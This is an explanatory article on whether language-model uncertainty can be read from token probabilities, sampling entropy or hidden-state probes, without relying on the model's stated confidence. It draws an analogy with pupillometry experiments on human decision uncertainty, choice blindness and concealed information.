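# Pupil dilation as a model for reading AI uncertainty without relying on self-report

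## Uncertainty, confidence and the two signals being compared

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It can give a confidence level along with its answer, in words ("fairly certain") or as a number ("95%"). Anyone acting on the answer would want to know how reliable that confidence level is. Since the model produces both, the question is whether the confidence level can be checked against anything besides the model's own report.

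People's pupils widen when they make uncertain decisions, so psychologists can use a camera to look for signs of uncertainty without asking people how sure they feel. Researchers have looked for a similar signal in language models, some quantity in a model's computation or behaviour that varies with its uncertainty and can be measured without asking the model for a report. Comparing the two requires care about what each signal measures, because people use "confidence" to mean several different things.

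### Correctness, report and implicit signal

Suppose a quiz host asks whether Rome or New York lies further north. Mira answers New York and says she is 95% sure. She is wrong, since Rome lies about one degree of latitude further north. Whether her answer is correct depends on geography and not on how confident she is. The 95% is her stated confidence, which she reports. Her pupils may also have widened as she chose, and their width is an implicit signal, meaning a measurable quantity that varies with uncertainty and that a researcher can read without asking for a report. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) mentions another implicit signal: rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a choice, so researchers can measure their confidence even though rats cannot report it.

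The report and the implicit signal are both evidence about decision uncertainty, the probability that a choice is wrong given the evidence the decider had. Nobody observes that probability directly, and a single answer cannot reveal it, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. Urai, Braun and Donner (2017), in *Pupil-linked arousal is driven by decision uncertainty and alters serial choice bias*, define it through a mathematical model instead. The decider gets a noisy impression of the evidence and compares it with a boundary between the two options. The further the impression falls from the boundary, the higher the confidence, and uncertainty is the complement of that confidence. What the person says about the choice plays no part in the definition. (That people's reports do match the probability of being right is a separate idea, the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, which *Confidence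 reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* disputes.)

In the quiz, Mira's impression might come from the weather. New York has much colder winters, so she places it well to the north. Her impression is far from the boundary, so her decision uncertainty is low, but it is on the wrong side, so her answer is wrong. An implicit signal that tracked her uncertainty perfectly would not reveal the error.

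Her friend Tom knows nothing about latitudes. He wavers between the two cities, picks Rome and, because he likes to sound decisive, also claims to be 95% sure. He is right, but his report misrepresents how unsure he was. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how large language models (LLMs) monitor their own processing, distinguishes the two problems. Calibration in the usual sense means that stated confidence matches accuracy, while "faithful calibration" means that it matches the answerer's internal uncertainty. An answerer can do well on one and badly on the other. An implicit signal bears most directly on cases like Tom's, while catching Mira's error requires checking a map.

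### How psychologists measure a pupil

The human pupil ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres across, and light accounts for most of the variation. *Methods in cognitive pupillometry* (Mathôt and Vilotijević, 2022) gives the example of a flash of light that might shrink the pupil by 4 millimetres and a hard calculation that might widen it by 0.1. An experimenter therefore keeps the brightness constant, and preferably the whole display, so that only the person's state differs between conditions. Mira would hear the question while looking at a fixed dot on an unchanging grey screen. The dot keeps her gaze in one place, because many eye trackers (cameras, usually infrared, with software that finds the pupil in each image) record a pupil seen from the side as smaller than it is. She would wait two or three seconds before pressing a key, because the press also widens the pupil. Pupil size also drifts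 over several seconds as alertness rises and falls. To remove the drift, the experimenter averages the size over a short window just before the question and subtracts that average from every later measurement, which leaves the pupil response.

The link between pupils and mental effort had long been known by 1960, as Mathôt (2018) points out in *Pupillometry*, but experiments by Eckhard Hess and James Polt, and then by Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty, brought it to psychologists' attention. Hess and Polt first showed people pictures, then in 1964 gave five people four mental multiplications. They reported that pupil diameter grew by an average of 10.8% for 7 × 8 and 21.6% for 16 × 23. Kahneman and Beatty showed that the pupil also widens while people hold items in memory. Part of the appeal, according to Laeng and colleagues (2012), in a review also called *Pupillometry*, is that the pupil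 gives a continuous measure whether or not the person is aware of the change. Early researchers filmed the eye at close range and measured the pupil frame by frame. *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess* (de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) found that Hess's camera mostly took one picture every two seconds and that his slide projector left a second of darkness between slides, enough to widen the pupils by itself. Using modern equipment and 182 people, the study confirmed that harder multiplications produce a larger peak in pupil size, but Hess's claims about differences between men and women did not replicate.

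### From text to token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software cuts the question into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them using information from earlier positions in the text. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) examines five small models with between 24 and 36 layers.

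From the last hidden state at the last position, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the quiz example, we can assume for simplicity that each city's name is a single token and that every other token's score is too low to matter. If Rome's score exceeds New York's by 2.2, Rome is exp(2.2), or about nine, times as probable, which gives Rome a probability of about 90% and New York about 10%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

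Uncertainty could show up at four points in this process. Stated confidence is the easiest to access, since a user only has to ask. But the model produces "95%" as tokens, just as it produces "Rome", and nothing in the procedure forces the number to match the probabilities that led to the answer.

Token probabilities are the most literal candidate for an implicit signal. They are easy to read when the answer is a single token, but the probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so "The more northerly of the two is Rome" scores lower than "Rome" although it means the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several versions in use, including the probability of one token, the likelihood of the whole sequence and a likelihood adjusted for length. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface may also withhold the probabilities, which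 *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives as one reason to use repeated sampling instead.

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. A researcher asks the model the same question, say, ten times and counts how often the answers agree. This takes ten times as much computing as a single answer, and the researcher must also judge which answers count as the same.

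Hidden states require the most access, because the researcher has to run the model and copy out its intermediate numbers. They are also available earliest. Ghosh and colleagues read them at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. A hidden state is a long list of numbers with no obvious entry for doubt, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to make a prediction from it.

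Some methods combine self-report with an implicit signal. Steyvers and Peters describe one in which the researcher asks the model whether its own earlier answer is true, then ignores the reply and reads the probabilities of "true" and "false". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar method for numerical confidence. The stated confidence begins with "0.", and the researchers average over the probabilities of all ten possible next digits instead of taking the one the model prints. Both methods read a quantity the user would never see, but the request for self-assessment has already shaped it, so they are weaker evidence of an independent check than a reading taken without such a request.

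### Scoring a confidence signal

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy, so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A scorer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. In the notation of Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*:

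ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total number. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is a different property, namely whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often that bet wins, counting ties as half a win. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

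Suppose Mira, Tom and a third player, Ines, each answer ten questions like the one about Rome, and each gets seven right. The scorer uses one bin for each confidence level a player states.

| Player | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 90% on five answers (four right), 50% on the other five (three right) | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Tom | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ines | 99% on her seven right answers, 98% on her three wrong ones | 0.30 | 1.00 |

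Mira is ten points too confident on half her answers and ten points too cautious on the other half, which gives an ECE of 0.10. For the AUROC, her seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 3, and they tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62.

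Tom is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of his answers to look up. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the general point that a constant guess equal to the overall accuracy always has perfect calibration. Ines is wildly overconfident, but her numbers are more useful than Tom's for choosing which answers to verify, because anyone who has learned her habits can accept every 99% and check every 98%.

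The ECE also depends on how the scorer draws the bins. If all ten of Mira's answers go into one bin, her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, so her ECE falls from 0.10 to 0. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which of two methods looks better. The AUROC uses no bins and depends only on the order of the scores. If Ines halved every number she gave, her AUROC would still be 1.

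That makes the AUROC the more natural measure for comparing pupils with models. A pupil response is measured in millimetres, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone fits a formula that converts millimetres into probabilities of being right. A researcher can calculate the AUROC without that formula, by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right answer came with the narrower pupil.

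The same holds for response entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary when someone puts the same question repeatedly. If pᵢ is the share of answers that give option i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A model that answers Rome half the time and New York half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. A 90/10 split gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Ten identical answers give 0. Researchers usually group answers by meaning before counting, so that "Rome" and "It's Rome" fall together; otherwise the measure would register changes of wording as doubt.

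Zero entropy does not mean the answer is right. A model that produces "New York" ten times out of ten is consistent but mistaken, like Mira. Entropy also depends on the temperature, a number by which the software divides the scores before applying the softmax. The 90/10 split assumes a temperature of 1. At 0.8, the temperature Ghosh and colleagues used for their samples, the gap between the two scores grows from 2.2 to 2.75, the split becomes roughly 94/6, and the entropy drops to about 0.33 bits. The model and its scores are the same in both cases, so entropies are comparable only between samples drawn at the same temperature.

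## Laboratory experiments on pupil size and uncertain decisions

Testing whether pupils widen with uncertainty requires a measure of uncertainty that comes from neither the pupil nor the person's own report. Urai and colleagues took theirs from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make judgements from noisy evidence. The theory leads to the counterintuitive prediction that people should be less sure of a wrong answer to an easy question than of a wrong answer to a hard one.

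### Why errors on easy trials should be the most uncertain

Suppose a person has to decide whether a cloud of dots is drifting up or down. When the dots drift up, the evidence has some positive strength μ, and the person's impression of it varies from trial to trial, following a bell curve centered on μ with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "up" if the impression is above zero and "down" if it is below, and is most uncertain when it is close to zero.

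Let μ be 0.5 when the evidence is weak and 2 when it is strong. If φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point, the share of correct answers is Φ(μ), and the average distance from the boundary is

correct answers: μ + φ(μ) / Φ(μ)

errors: φ(μ) / (1 − Φ(μ)) − μ

Urai and colleagues apply Φ again to convert a distance into a probability of being right. For example, an impression 1 unit from the boundary gives Φ(1), or 84%, so the uncertainty is 16%.

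| Evidence and outcome | Share of trials at that strength | Average distance from boundary | Uncertainty at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, correct | 98% | 2.06 | 2% |
| Weak, correct | 69% | 1.01 | 16% |
| Weak, error | 31% | 0.64 | 26% |
| Strong, error | 2% | 0.37 | 36% |

Errors on strong trials are rare because the noise has to push the impression more than 2 units in the wrong direction. When it does, the impression usually lands just past the boundary, because the bell curve falls steeply at that distance. Weak evidence starts half a unit from the boundary, so ordinary noise can push the impression well past it.

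Errors on easy trials are the most informative for distinguishing a signal of decision uncertainty from one that only reflects stimulus difficulty. Both signals should be low when a person gets an easy trial right, but only the uncertainty signal should be high when the person gets it wrong.

Under the model, accuracy should also fall towards 50%, but no lower, as uncertainty rises, because an answer based on an impression right on the boundary is no better than a guess. Uncertainty should also predict accuracy among trials of equal difficulty. When μ is 0.5, for example, answers are right 56% of the time if the impression lies within half a unit of the boundary and 76% of the time if it lies further out.

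All of this assumes that errors come from random noise around evidence that points the right way. Mira's mistake about Rome and New York came instead from misleading evidence. The dot experiments have almost no errors of that kind, so they don't show what pupils do when someone has been misled.

### Pupils between the choice and the feedback

In an experiment by Urai and colleagues, 27 people watched two clouds of dots in succession on each trial. In the first cloud, 70% of the dots moved in a common direction, and the observers judged whether the second had more or less shared motion. Each person did 2,500 trials over five sessions. Because randomly placed dots make some trials easier than intended, the researchers used a motion filter to estimate how much evidence each trial contained. The observers answered by pressing a button, and 1.5 to 2.5 seconds later a tone indicated whether they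 were right. The researchers averaged pupil size over the last quarter of a second before the tone, so the tone could not have affected it.

Pupils were narrowest after correct answers on strong evidence and widest after errors on strong evidence, as the model predicts. Wider pupils also went with lower accuracy and, in a separate analysis, with lower sensitivity to the evidence. Accuracy did not drop below 50% on the trials with the widest pupils, which is consistent with pupil size tracking uncertainty, because people who are guessing should be right about half the time. If pupils had widened because people noticed that they had just pressed the wrong button, nearly all the answers on those trials could have been wrong.

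Response time was the most obvious alternative explanation, because it followed the same pattern. The pupil reacts slowly, so a longer decision can leave it wider even if the signal from the brain is no stronger. The researchers therefore used regression to remove the part of the pupil response that response time could predict, and the pattern remained. Response time and pupil response were also only weakly correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.087 across observers.

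Pupil size also predicted how likely observers were to repeat their choice on the next trial. The trials were independent, so observers gained nothing by considering their previous choice, but most did so, and more of them tended to repeat it than to switch. The tendency to repeat appeared after small pupil responses and vanished after large ones. Among people who already switched too often, large pupil responses were followed by even more switching, so uncertainty was not simply prompting people to correct a bad habit. Slow responses were also followed by a weaker tendency to repeat, but not by a stronger tendency to switch, so pupil size provided information that response time did not. It is less clear whether arousal causes the switching, because the researchers measured pupils without manipulating arousal.

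Colizoli, de Gee and colleagues (2018), in *Task-evoked pupil responses reflect internal belief states*, repeated the test with feedback that counted towards a payment and came much later, 3.5 to 11.5 seconds after the choice. Fifteen people, including two of the researchers, judged whether dots moved up or down, and got about 71% of the hard trials and 88% of the easy ones right. The researchers compared two models of confidence, one in which it depends on the person's noisy impression of the stimulus and one in which it depends only on the stimulus. Before feedback, pupils were wider after easy errors than after hard errors, which only the first model predicts. The statistical support was moderate, as expected with 15 people. The combined effect of difficulty and correctness was significant in the last half second before feedback (p = 0.022) but not quite in a window 3 to 6 seconds after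 the choice (p = 0.062).

The main analysis used trials in which people waited at least 7.5 seconds to learn whether they had been right. In the same people, the pupil's response to a simple tone died away within about 3 seconds, so something kept the pupil wide during the wait, and the widening just before feedback cannot be left over from the moment of decision.

After feedback, pupils were wider when the news was bad than when it was good, and hard errors now produced a larger response than easy ones. Colizoli and colleagues explain this as a prediction error, the gap between the reward a person expected and the reward they received. Someone who has made an easy error already doubts the answer, so learning that it was wrong is less disappointing. A researcher who measured the pupil a few seconds too late would therefore rank the errors in the opposite order. The team did not find this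 reversal when they reanalyzed the data from the 2017 experiment. This may be because feedback carried no money in that experiment, but the two experiments also differed in their task, timing and participants.

### Pupils and the confidence people report

In both experiments, uncertainty is a quantity in a model. Colizoli and colleagues point out that their model does not specify how this quantity relates to the confidence people feel or report. To study that relationship, researchers have to ask people how confident they are.

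In *Relating Pupil Dilation and Metacognitive Confidence during Auditory Decision-Making*, Lempert, Chen and Fleming (2015) studied pupil size and confidence using sounds, so that changes in light would not affect the pupil. Their analysis covers 35 people who heard one second of clicks through headphones, decided which ear had received more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The software made the task harder after two correct answers and easier after an error. This kept everyone between 69% and 75% correct, so nobody could seem more confident simply by being better at the task.

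The pupil responds to brain activity with a delay, so its width at any moment combines responses to several earlier events. The researchers modeled the pupil trace as a sum of delayed responses, each peaking 0.93 seconds after its cause. The four possible causes were the start of the clicks, the whole period of deciding, the button press, and the wait between the press and the rating. For each cause, they estimated whether its contribution varied with confidence, after accounting for the remaining differences in difficulty.

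Pupil dilation was related to confidence only while people were deciding. Their pupils widened more during choices in which they later reported low confidence. The effect held for correct answers alone, so it was not just a reaction to mistakes. Among errors, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.07), perhaps because there were fewer errors than correct answers.

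After the button press, confidence had no reliable relation to pupil size in the group as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with the other two experiments, where pupil size after the choice varied with uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues never told people whether they were right, and perhaps waiting for feedback sustains uncertainty more than waiting for a rating scale does. No experiment described here tested this by changing only whether people expected feedback.

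The same study looked at metacognitive accuracy, meaning how well a person's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this as an area under a curve, similar to the AUROC, and individual scores ranged from 0.48, about chance, to 0.76. On correct trials, this score correlated at 0.46 with the relation between confidence and pupil size after the choice. People with better metacognition tended to have larger pupil responses when they were more confident, the reverse of the pattern during the decision. Lempert and colleagues take this as a sign that people with good insight keep evaluating a choice after making it. The evidence is thin, because the corresponding correlation before the choice was 0.13 and the difference between the two was not significant in a sample of 35.

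Reported confidence doesn't always follow the signal detection model. In *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026) asked people to judge whether striped patches or moving dots tilted to one side or the other of a 45-degree line. When the researchers made the task easier by increasing the tilt, confidence on errors fell, as the model predicts. When they made it easier by making the stimulus clearer, with stronger contrast or more dots moving together, confidence on errors rose. Both effects were clear among the 55 people who judged the patches but were only trends among the 17 who judged the dots.

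A small change to the model shows how this can happen. The earlier calculation assumes that the person cannot tell whether the evidence is strong or weak. If the person knows its strength μ, the probability of being right at distance d from the boundary becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μd))

This gives 65% for the average weak error and 81% for the average strong error. A person who can see that the picture is sharp has good reason to trust even a faint impression, and so becomes more confident in errors on easy trials. Xue and colleagues similarly suggest that people notice when a stimulus is clear and raise their confidence overall.

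This complicates the pupil results. Colizoli and colleagues made their task easier by having more dots move together, which changed the clarity of the motion. Their 15 participants would probably have reported *more* confidence on easy errors, but their pupils were wider on those errors, as if confidence were lower. The participants gave no confidence ratings, so this mismatch is inferred from two different groups. If the inference is right, pupil size tracked something closer to the model's uncertainty than to the confidence people would have stated. This complication does not apply to the 2017 experiment, because its observers were judging the amount of shared motion itself.

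Xue and colleagues also trained 30 small artificial neural networks on the striped patches and used the size of each network's output as a measure of its confidence. The networks were less confident in their errors when the task was easier, whichever way the researchers made it easier. This suggests people's reports include some further adjustment that a simple readout of the decision lacks.

### Wide pupils without doubt about the answer

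Pupils also widen in tasks where the right answer is clear. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "green" printed in pink ink and has to name the ink color. In the flanker task, distracting symbols surround a target. In the Simon task, the target may appear on the left of the screen while the correct key is on the right. Psychologists call a trial incongruent when the distracting information points to the wrong response. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, a 2018 review of such experiments, reports that many studies found larger pupils on incongruent trials.

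The effect on pupil size is tiny. *Does conflict help or hurt cognitive control?* (2015) measured it at 0.015 millimetres across flanker and Stroop tasks. *Pupil dilation in the Simon task as a marker of conflict processing* (2013) gives a typical figure of about 0.02 millimetres and suggests that a much larger change may have hidden the effect in an earlier Simon experiment, where the pupil constricted and recovered by about a millimetre on each trial, probably in reaction to light.

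The effect does not depend on mistakes either. *A closer look at cognitive control* (2015) found that pupils were larger on correct incongruent Stroop trials than on correct congruent ones, from roughly 0.9 to 2.1 seconds after the word appeared. A person who correctly says "pink" may have struggled to hold back "green", but can be quite sure afterwards that pink was right. Researchers usually interpret the larger pupil as a sign of the effort of overriding the wrong response. Low confidence often comes with effort too, so comparing hard decisions with easy ones cannot separate the two. The errors on easy trials in the dot experiments are better evidence that pupil size reflects uncertainty, because the stimulus itself was not demanding.

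Uncertainty can also arise from lapses of attention that the experimenter didn't plan. In *Pupil diameter reflects uncertainty in attentional selection during visual search*, Geng, Blumenfeld and colleagues (2015) had people look for an upright or upside-down letter "t" next to a distractor. In the first two experiments, they varied how often the distractor was the more eye-catching of the two, expecting pupils to be larger when an eye-catching distractor was still a novelty. This made no reliable difference to pupil size. Pupils were larger on trials where responses were slow or wrong, a pattern that would have been missed if trials were sorted only by intended difficulty. The researchers attribute it to fluctuations in attention.

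### Larger pupils with higher confidence

Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues (2026), in *Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes*, tested whether the relation between pupil size and low confidence extended to other kinds of thinking. They expected it to, citing the click experiment. Sixty young adults did three tasks with pictures of figures built from cubes: working out which of two figures was a rotated copy of a third, picking out figures they had memorised, and matching figures by the number of cubes. Two seconds after the pictures disappeared, a four-point confidence scale appeared, and the researchers measured how much the pupil widened during the next 1.7 seconds.

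In all three tasks, the pupil widened more when people gave *higher* ratings. The response was largest at the top of the scale and smaller one step down, with no difference between the lowest two levels. The ratings were sensible, since more confident answers were faster and more often right. High ratings were far more common than low ones, but the result held after the researchers allowed for the number of trials at each level.

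Lenzoni and colleagues think timing probably explains the difference. The click experiment found its effect while people were still deciding, when a wide pupil could reflect uncertainty and the effort of resolving it. In the cube tasks, measurement began when people were already judging their own answers. They might then have paid more attention to a clear sense of having been right than to a vague one. Lenzoni and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the larger pupils simply reflect greater mental engagement. The click experiment offers some support for the idea that the link between confidence and pupil size reverses over time, since people with good metacognition had larger pupils after choosing when they were more confident.

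How the researchers measured the pupil could also have contributed. They took the largest size between 0.7 and 1.7 seconds after the scale appeared and subtracted the smallest size between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds. A pupil still shrinking back after an uncertain decision would show a smaller rise during the rating, even though it was wider overall. Colizoli and colleagues found that such widening can last many seconds. Before taking the difference, the team also rescaled each trial by its own variability, so the result describes the shape of the response within a trial, not its size in millimetres. Neither point shows that the finding is an artefact, but together they give "larger pupils" a narrower meaning here than in the other experiments.

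Timing alone can't explain all the results. In the dot experiments, pupils were wider after the choice when people were more uncertain, but under the simplest version of the timing account, this relation should have reversed by then. The participants were waiting for feedback rather than rating themselves, so what a person is doing at that moment may matter more than how long ago they chose.

Other studies have found the opposite, with larger or faster pupil responses *before* the answer going with high confidence. Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024), in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, had 14 people compare two clouds of dots and say whether they were sure. Changes in the pupil before the response correlated with confidence. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, a news report on the study, adds that faster widening went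 with higher confidence. Speed of change is a different measure from size, so this doesn't directly contradict the click experiment. But Dolan (2026), in *Your eyes reveal how strongly you believe fake news*, describes a study by Silvana Lozito and colleagues that did measure size. In it, 28 adults read news headlines, judged each one true or fake, and bet up to 99 cents on their answer. Their pupils were wider while they looked at headlines they later judged with high confidence. A political headline can stir strong feelings in someone who is certain about it, while a cloud of dots presumably doesn't. That might explain the difference, though nobody has tested it by running both tasks on the same people.

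Lenzoni and colleagues' second result did match their prediction. In a separate task, people saw colour words and pressed a button when the word matched its ink colour. They had to avoid pressing it if the two differed or if the same word had just appeared, and after every trial they said whether they had made an error. The 48 people in the analysis noticed about 75% of their errors. Measured relative to each trial's own variability, the pupil response averaged 1.36 after errors they noticed, 0.88 after errors they missed and 0.12 after correct responses.

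Uncertainty explains this ordering poorly. The pupil was widest when people noticed an error, and someone who notices an error is fairly certain of having made one. The authors suggest that monitoring one's performance, conflict between responses and the emotional reaction to a mistake may all play a part. After missed errors, the pupil also differed from its usual state after a correct answer, although the person reported nothing wrong. But conflict or surprise could have widened the pupil whether or not the brain had registered a mistake. People made these errors by pressing when the word and ink clashed or when a word repeated, and such trials were less common than those that called for a press. The comparison between noticed and missed errors is more secure, since both kinds occurred on trials of this type.

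The two results also seem to have separate causes. People with large pupil responses in one cube task tended to have large ones in the others, but not necessarily in the error task.

### From average differences to single answers

The evidence that pupil size tracks uncertainty is strongest for simple perceptual choices, during the decision or the wait for feedback. The relationship holds on average, and it does not extend to the moment when a person rates an answer, or to every subject. It also applies only to comparisons between trials from the same person. Lempert and colleagues divided each measurement by the person's pupil size just before the trial, and Urai and colleagues rescaled each run of the experiment before comparing trials, so neither study gives a pupil width in millimetres above which a new person can be assumed to be unsure.

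A real average difference in pupil response can still be a poor guide to any single answer. Suppose a person gives 1,900 right answers and 600 wrong ones, and their pupil responses are larger on the wrong ones by an average of a fifth of a standard deviation. With that many trials, the difference is more than four times its standard error, so a researcher would easily detect it. But if the responses for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, pupil size separates the two with an AUROC of only about 0.56, barely above chance. These numbers are invented, but they fit PsyPost's report of the 14-person study, in which pupil responses predicted confidence only modestly.

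More precise cameras would help only up to a point, because uncertainty predicts errors imperfectly. In the signal detection model with weak evidence (μ = 0.5), a researcher who knew every impression's exact distance from the boundary would still predict errors with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Many right answers come from impressions close to the boundary, and some wrong ones come from impressions far from it.

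## Experiments in which the pupil and the person's report disagree

An implicit signal can correct what people say only when the two disagree. The useful cases are those where the pupil widens although the person claims to be sure or says nothing. The person may be unaware of whatever is driving the pupil response, and so give an honest report that leaves it out. Or they may be aware of it and withhold it, as Tom did when he claimed to be 95% sure about Rome.

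### Confident answers to an ambiguous sound

The best evidence for a lack of access comes from Shepard tones. Each consists of several pure tones an octave apart, so a listener can tell that the note is a C sharp, for example, but not which octave it belongs to. According to *Auditory event-related potentials associated with perceptual reversals of bistable pitch motion*, people who hear two Shepard tones in a row hear the pitch move by the shorter distance between them. From C sharp to D, they hear a rise of one semitone, although a fall of eleven would fit the sound equally well. An octave has twelve semitones, so when the notes are six semitones (a tritone) apart, the rise and the fall are equally large. Listeners still confidently report hearing one or the other.

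Whether a person hears a tritone rise or fall depends on the listener and on the starting note. According to *Pitch Class and Envelope Effects in the Tritone Paradox*, people typically hear some tritones clearly rise and some clearly fall, and can hear others either way. Researchers therefore have to work out from each listener's answers which tritones are ambiguous for that person.

In *An implicit representation of stimulus ambiguity in pupil size*, Graves, Egré and colleagues (2021) played people pairs of Shepard tones, including tritones. The listeners said whether the pitch had gone up or down and how confident they were, while an eye tracker recorded their pupils. Nobody told them that some pairs were ambiguous. The researchers measured ambiguity by the entropy of each listener's answers, so a pair counted as most ambiguous if the listener heard it rise half the time and fall the other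 half.

In both of the study's experiments, listeners gave different answers to the same sound on different trials, but their reports showed no sign that they had noticed the ambiguity. Yet their pupils widened more for the more ambiguous sound pairs. Response entropy also predicted pupil size after the researchers controlled for stated confidence.

An ambiguous tritone has no correct answer, so these listeners were not overconfident in the usual sense. A listener who says she is sure the pitch rose may be accurately describing what she heard that time, but her report leaves out that she might well hear it fall the next time. How much the pupil and the report conflict therefore depends on how listeners understood the confidence question. If they were rating how clear the sound seemed, both measurements could be accurate.

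The data support the conclusion that the pupil response carries information the report lacks. The researchers' summary, "the eye knows what the I doesn't," quoted in a news item from ENS-PSL, the Paris university where some of them work, goes further than the data. Two interpretations of nearly equal strength might compete in the brain and raise arousal without anything in the brain registering that the sound is ambiguous.

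Pupils might also widen because people notice their perception changing, or because they are about to press a key to report it. In *Access to perceptual ambiguity*, a summary for the French funding agency ANR, project coordinator Egré responds that the listeners did not know a sound could change direction and had not been asked to watch for it.

### Photographs that people had not chosen

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, and asked them to explain their choice. People pointed out the swap on only 13% of such trials. On most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and many have taken it as evidence that people know little about their own decisions.

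Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people had noticed the swap and kept quiet. They had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs on a computer. On 8 of the 30 trials, the computer showed the photograph the person had not chosen. It stayed on the screen for five seconds so the researchers could measure the pupil before the person explained the choice aloud. They also matched the photographs for brightness.

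People objected to 185 of the 328 switches, or 56%. Afterwards the researchers told them about the switches and asked them to mark the switched pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs. They marked 115 of the 138 switches they had said nothing about, and on average each person wrongly marked fewer than one unswitched pair. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment. Most of the others who explained an earlier silence said they had thought they had pressed the wrong key.

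Pupils widened more on switched trials than on unswitched ones, both when people objected and when they stayed silent but marked the switch later. The extra widening was 0.65 standardised units in the first case and 0.53 in the second, with no reliable difference between them. Only 16 usable pupil recordings came from switches that people neither mentioned nor marked. For those, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the pupil responded.

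Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detected the switches but were reluctant to say so. Marking a pair on the sheet does not prove this, because a person could have worked out the switch in hindsight. Someone who remembers explaining a photograph of a boat, and now finds the lighthouse beside it much prettier, might infer that the computer had switched them. But before the researchers revealed anything, they asked whether people had noticed something special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the switches. Some had also complained during the experiment about earlier switches they had let pass.

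The researchers repeated the experiment with black-and-white photographs of women's faces and 23 new people, who objected to 60% of the switches. This time, people later marked only 20 of the 68 switches they had let pass, yet their pupils had widened even on trials they neither mentioned nor marked. This doesn't establish detection without awareness, because people may have noticed those switches and then forgotten them. They also failed to mark almost half the switches they had objected to aloud, so they had evidently forgotten many they once knew about.

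An earlier choice-blindness study by Pärnamets and colleagues (2023) also found wider pupils on switched trials that people accepted. They concluded that people were unaware of the switch and that the wider pupils may have reflected extra mental effort. Grassi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about awareness from a similar pupil response. They argue that the earlier study had no memory test, so its accepted trials probably included many switches that people had noticed.

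The pupil response in these experiments probably reflected surprise at seeing the wrong photograph. It did not vary reliably with how confident people had been in their choice. The experiments show that a person can withhold something the pupil reflects, but not that people were hiding doubts about a decision.

### Cards that people tried to hide

A concealed information test is used to find out whether a person recognises something, such as a detail of a crime that only the culprit would know. The examiner presents the critical item among irrelevant ones and checks whether the person's body responds differently to it. Foucher and Huckauf (2026), in *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, used this test in a card game. Participants picked a number from 1 to 6 and wrote it down, so they knew which one they had picked. They sat facing a colleague of the researchers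 who pretended to be a mentalist. Six cards then appeared one at a time, for five seconds each. In different sessions, participants had to let the mentalist identify their card from their eyes, prevent this, or make the mentalist believe they had picked another card. The mentalist knew neither the card nor the instruction.

People's pupils widened more for the card they had chosen, even when they were trying to hide it. People hiding their card also blinked less and made fewer but longer fixations (pauses between eye movements). These effects were stronger when they looked at the mentalist.

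After the cards, the mentalist asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the number was even. Participants answered truthfully in the session where they were revealing their card and falsely in the other two. They took longer to answer when lying, but their eye measures changed little, possibly because a spoken question about even numbers shows no card to recognise. The pupil response was evidence of recognition and shouldn't be treated as a general sign that a statement is false.

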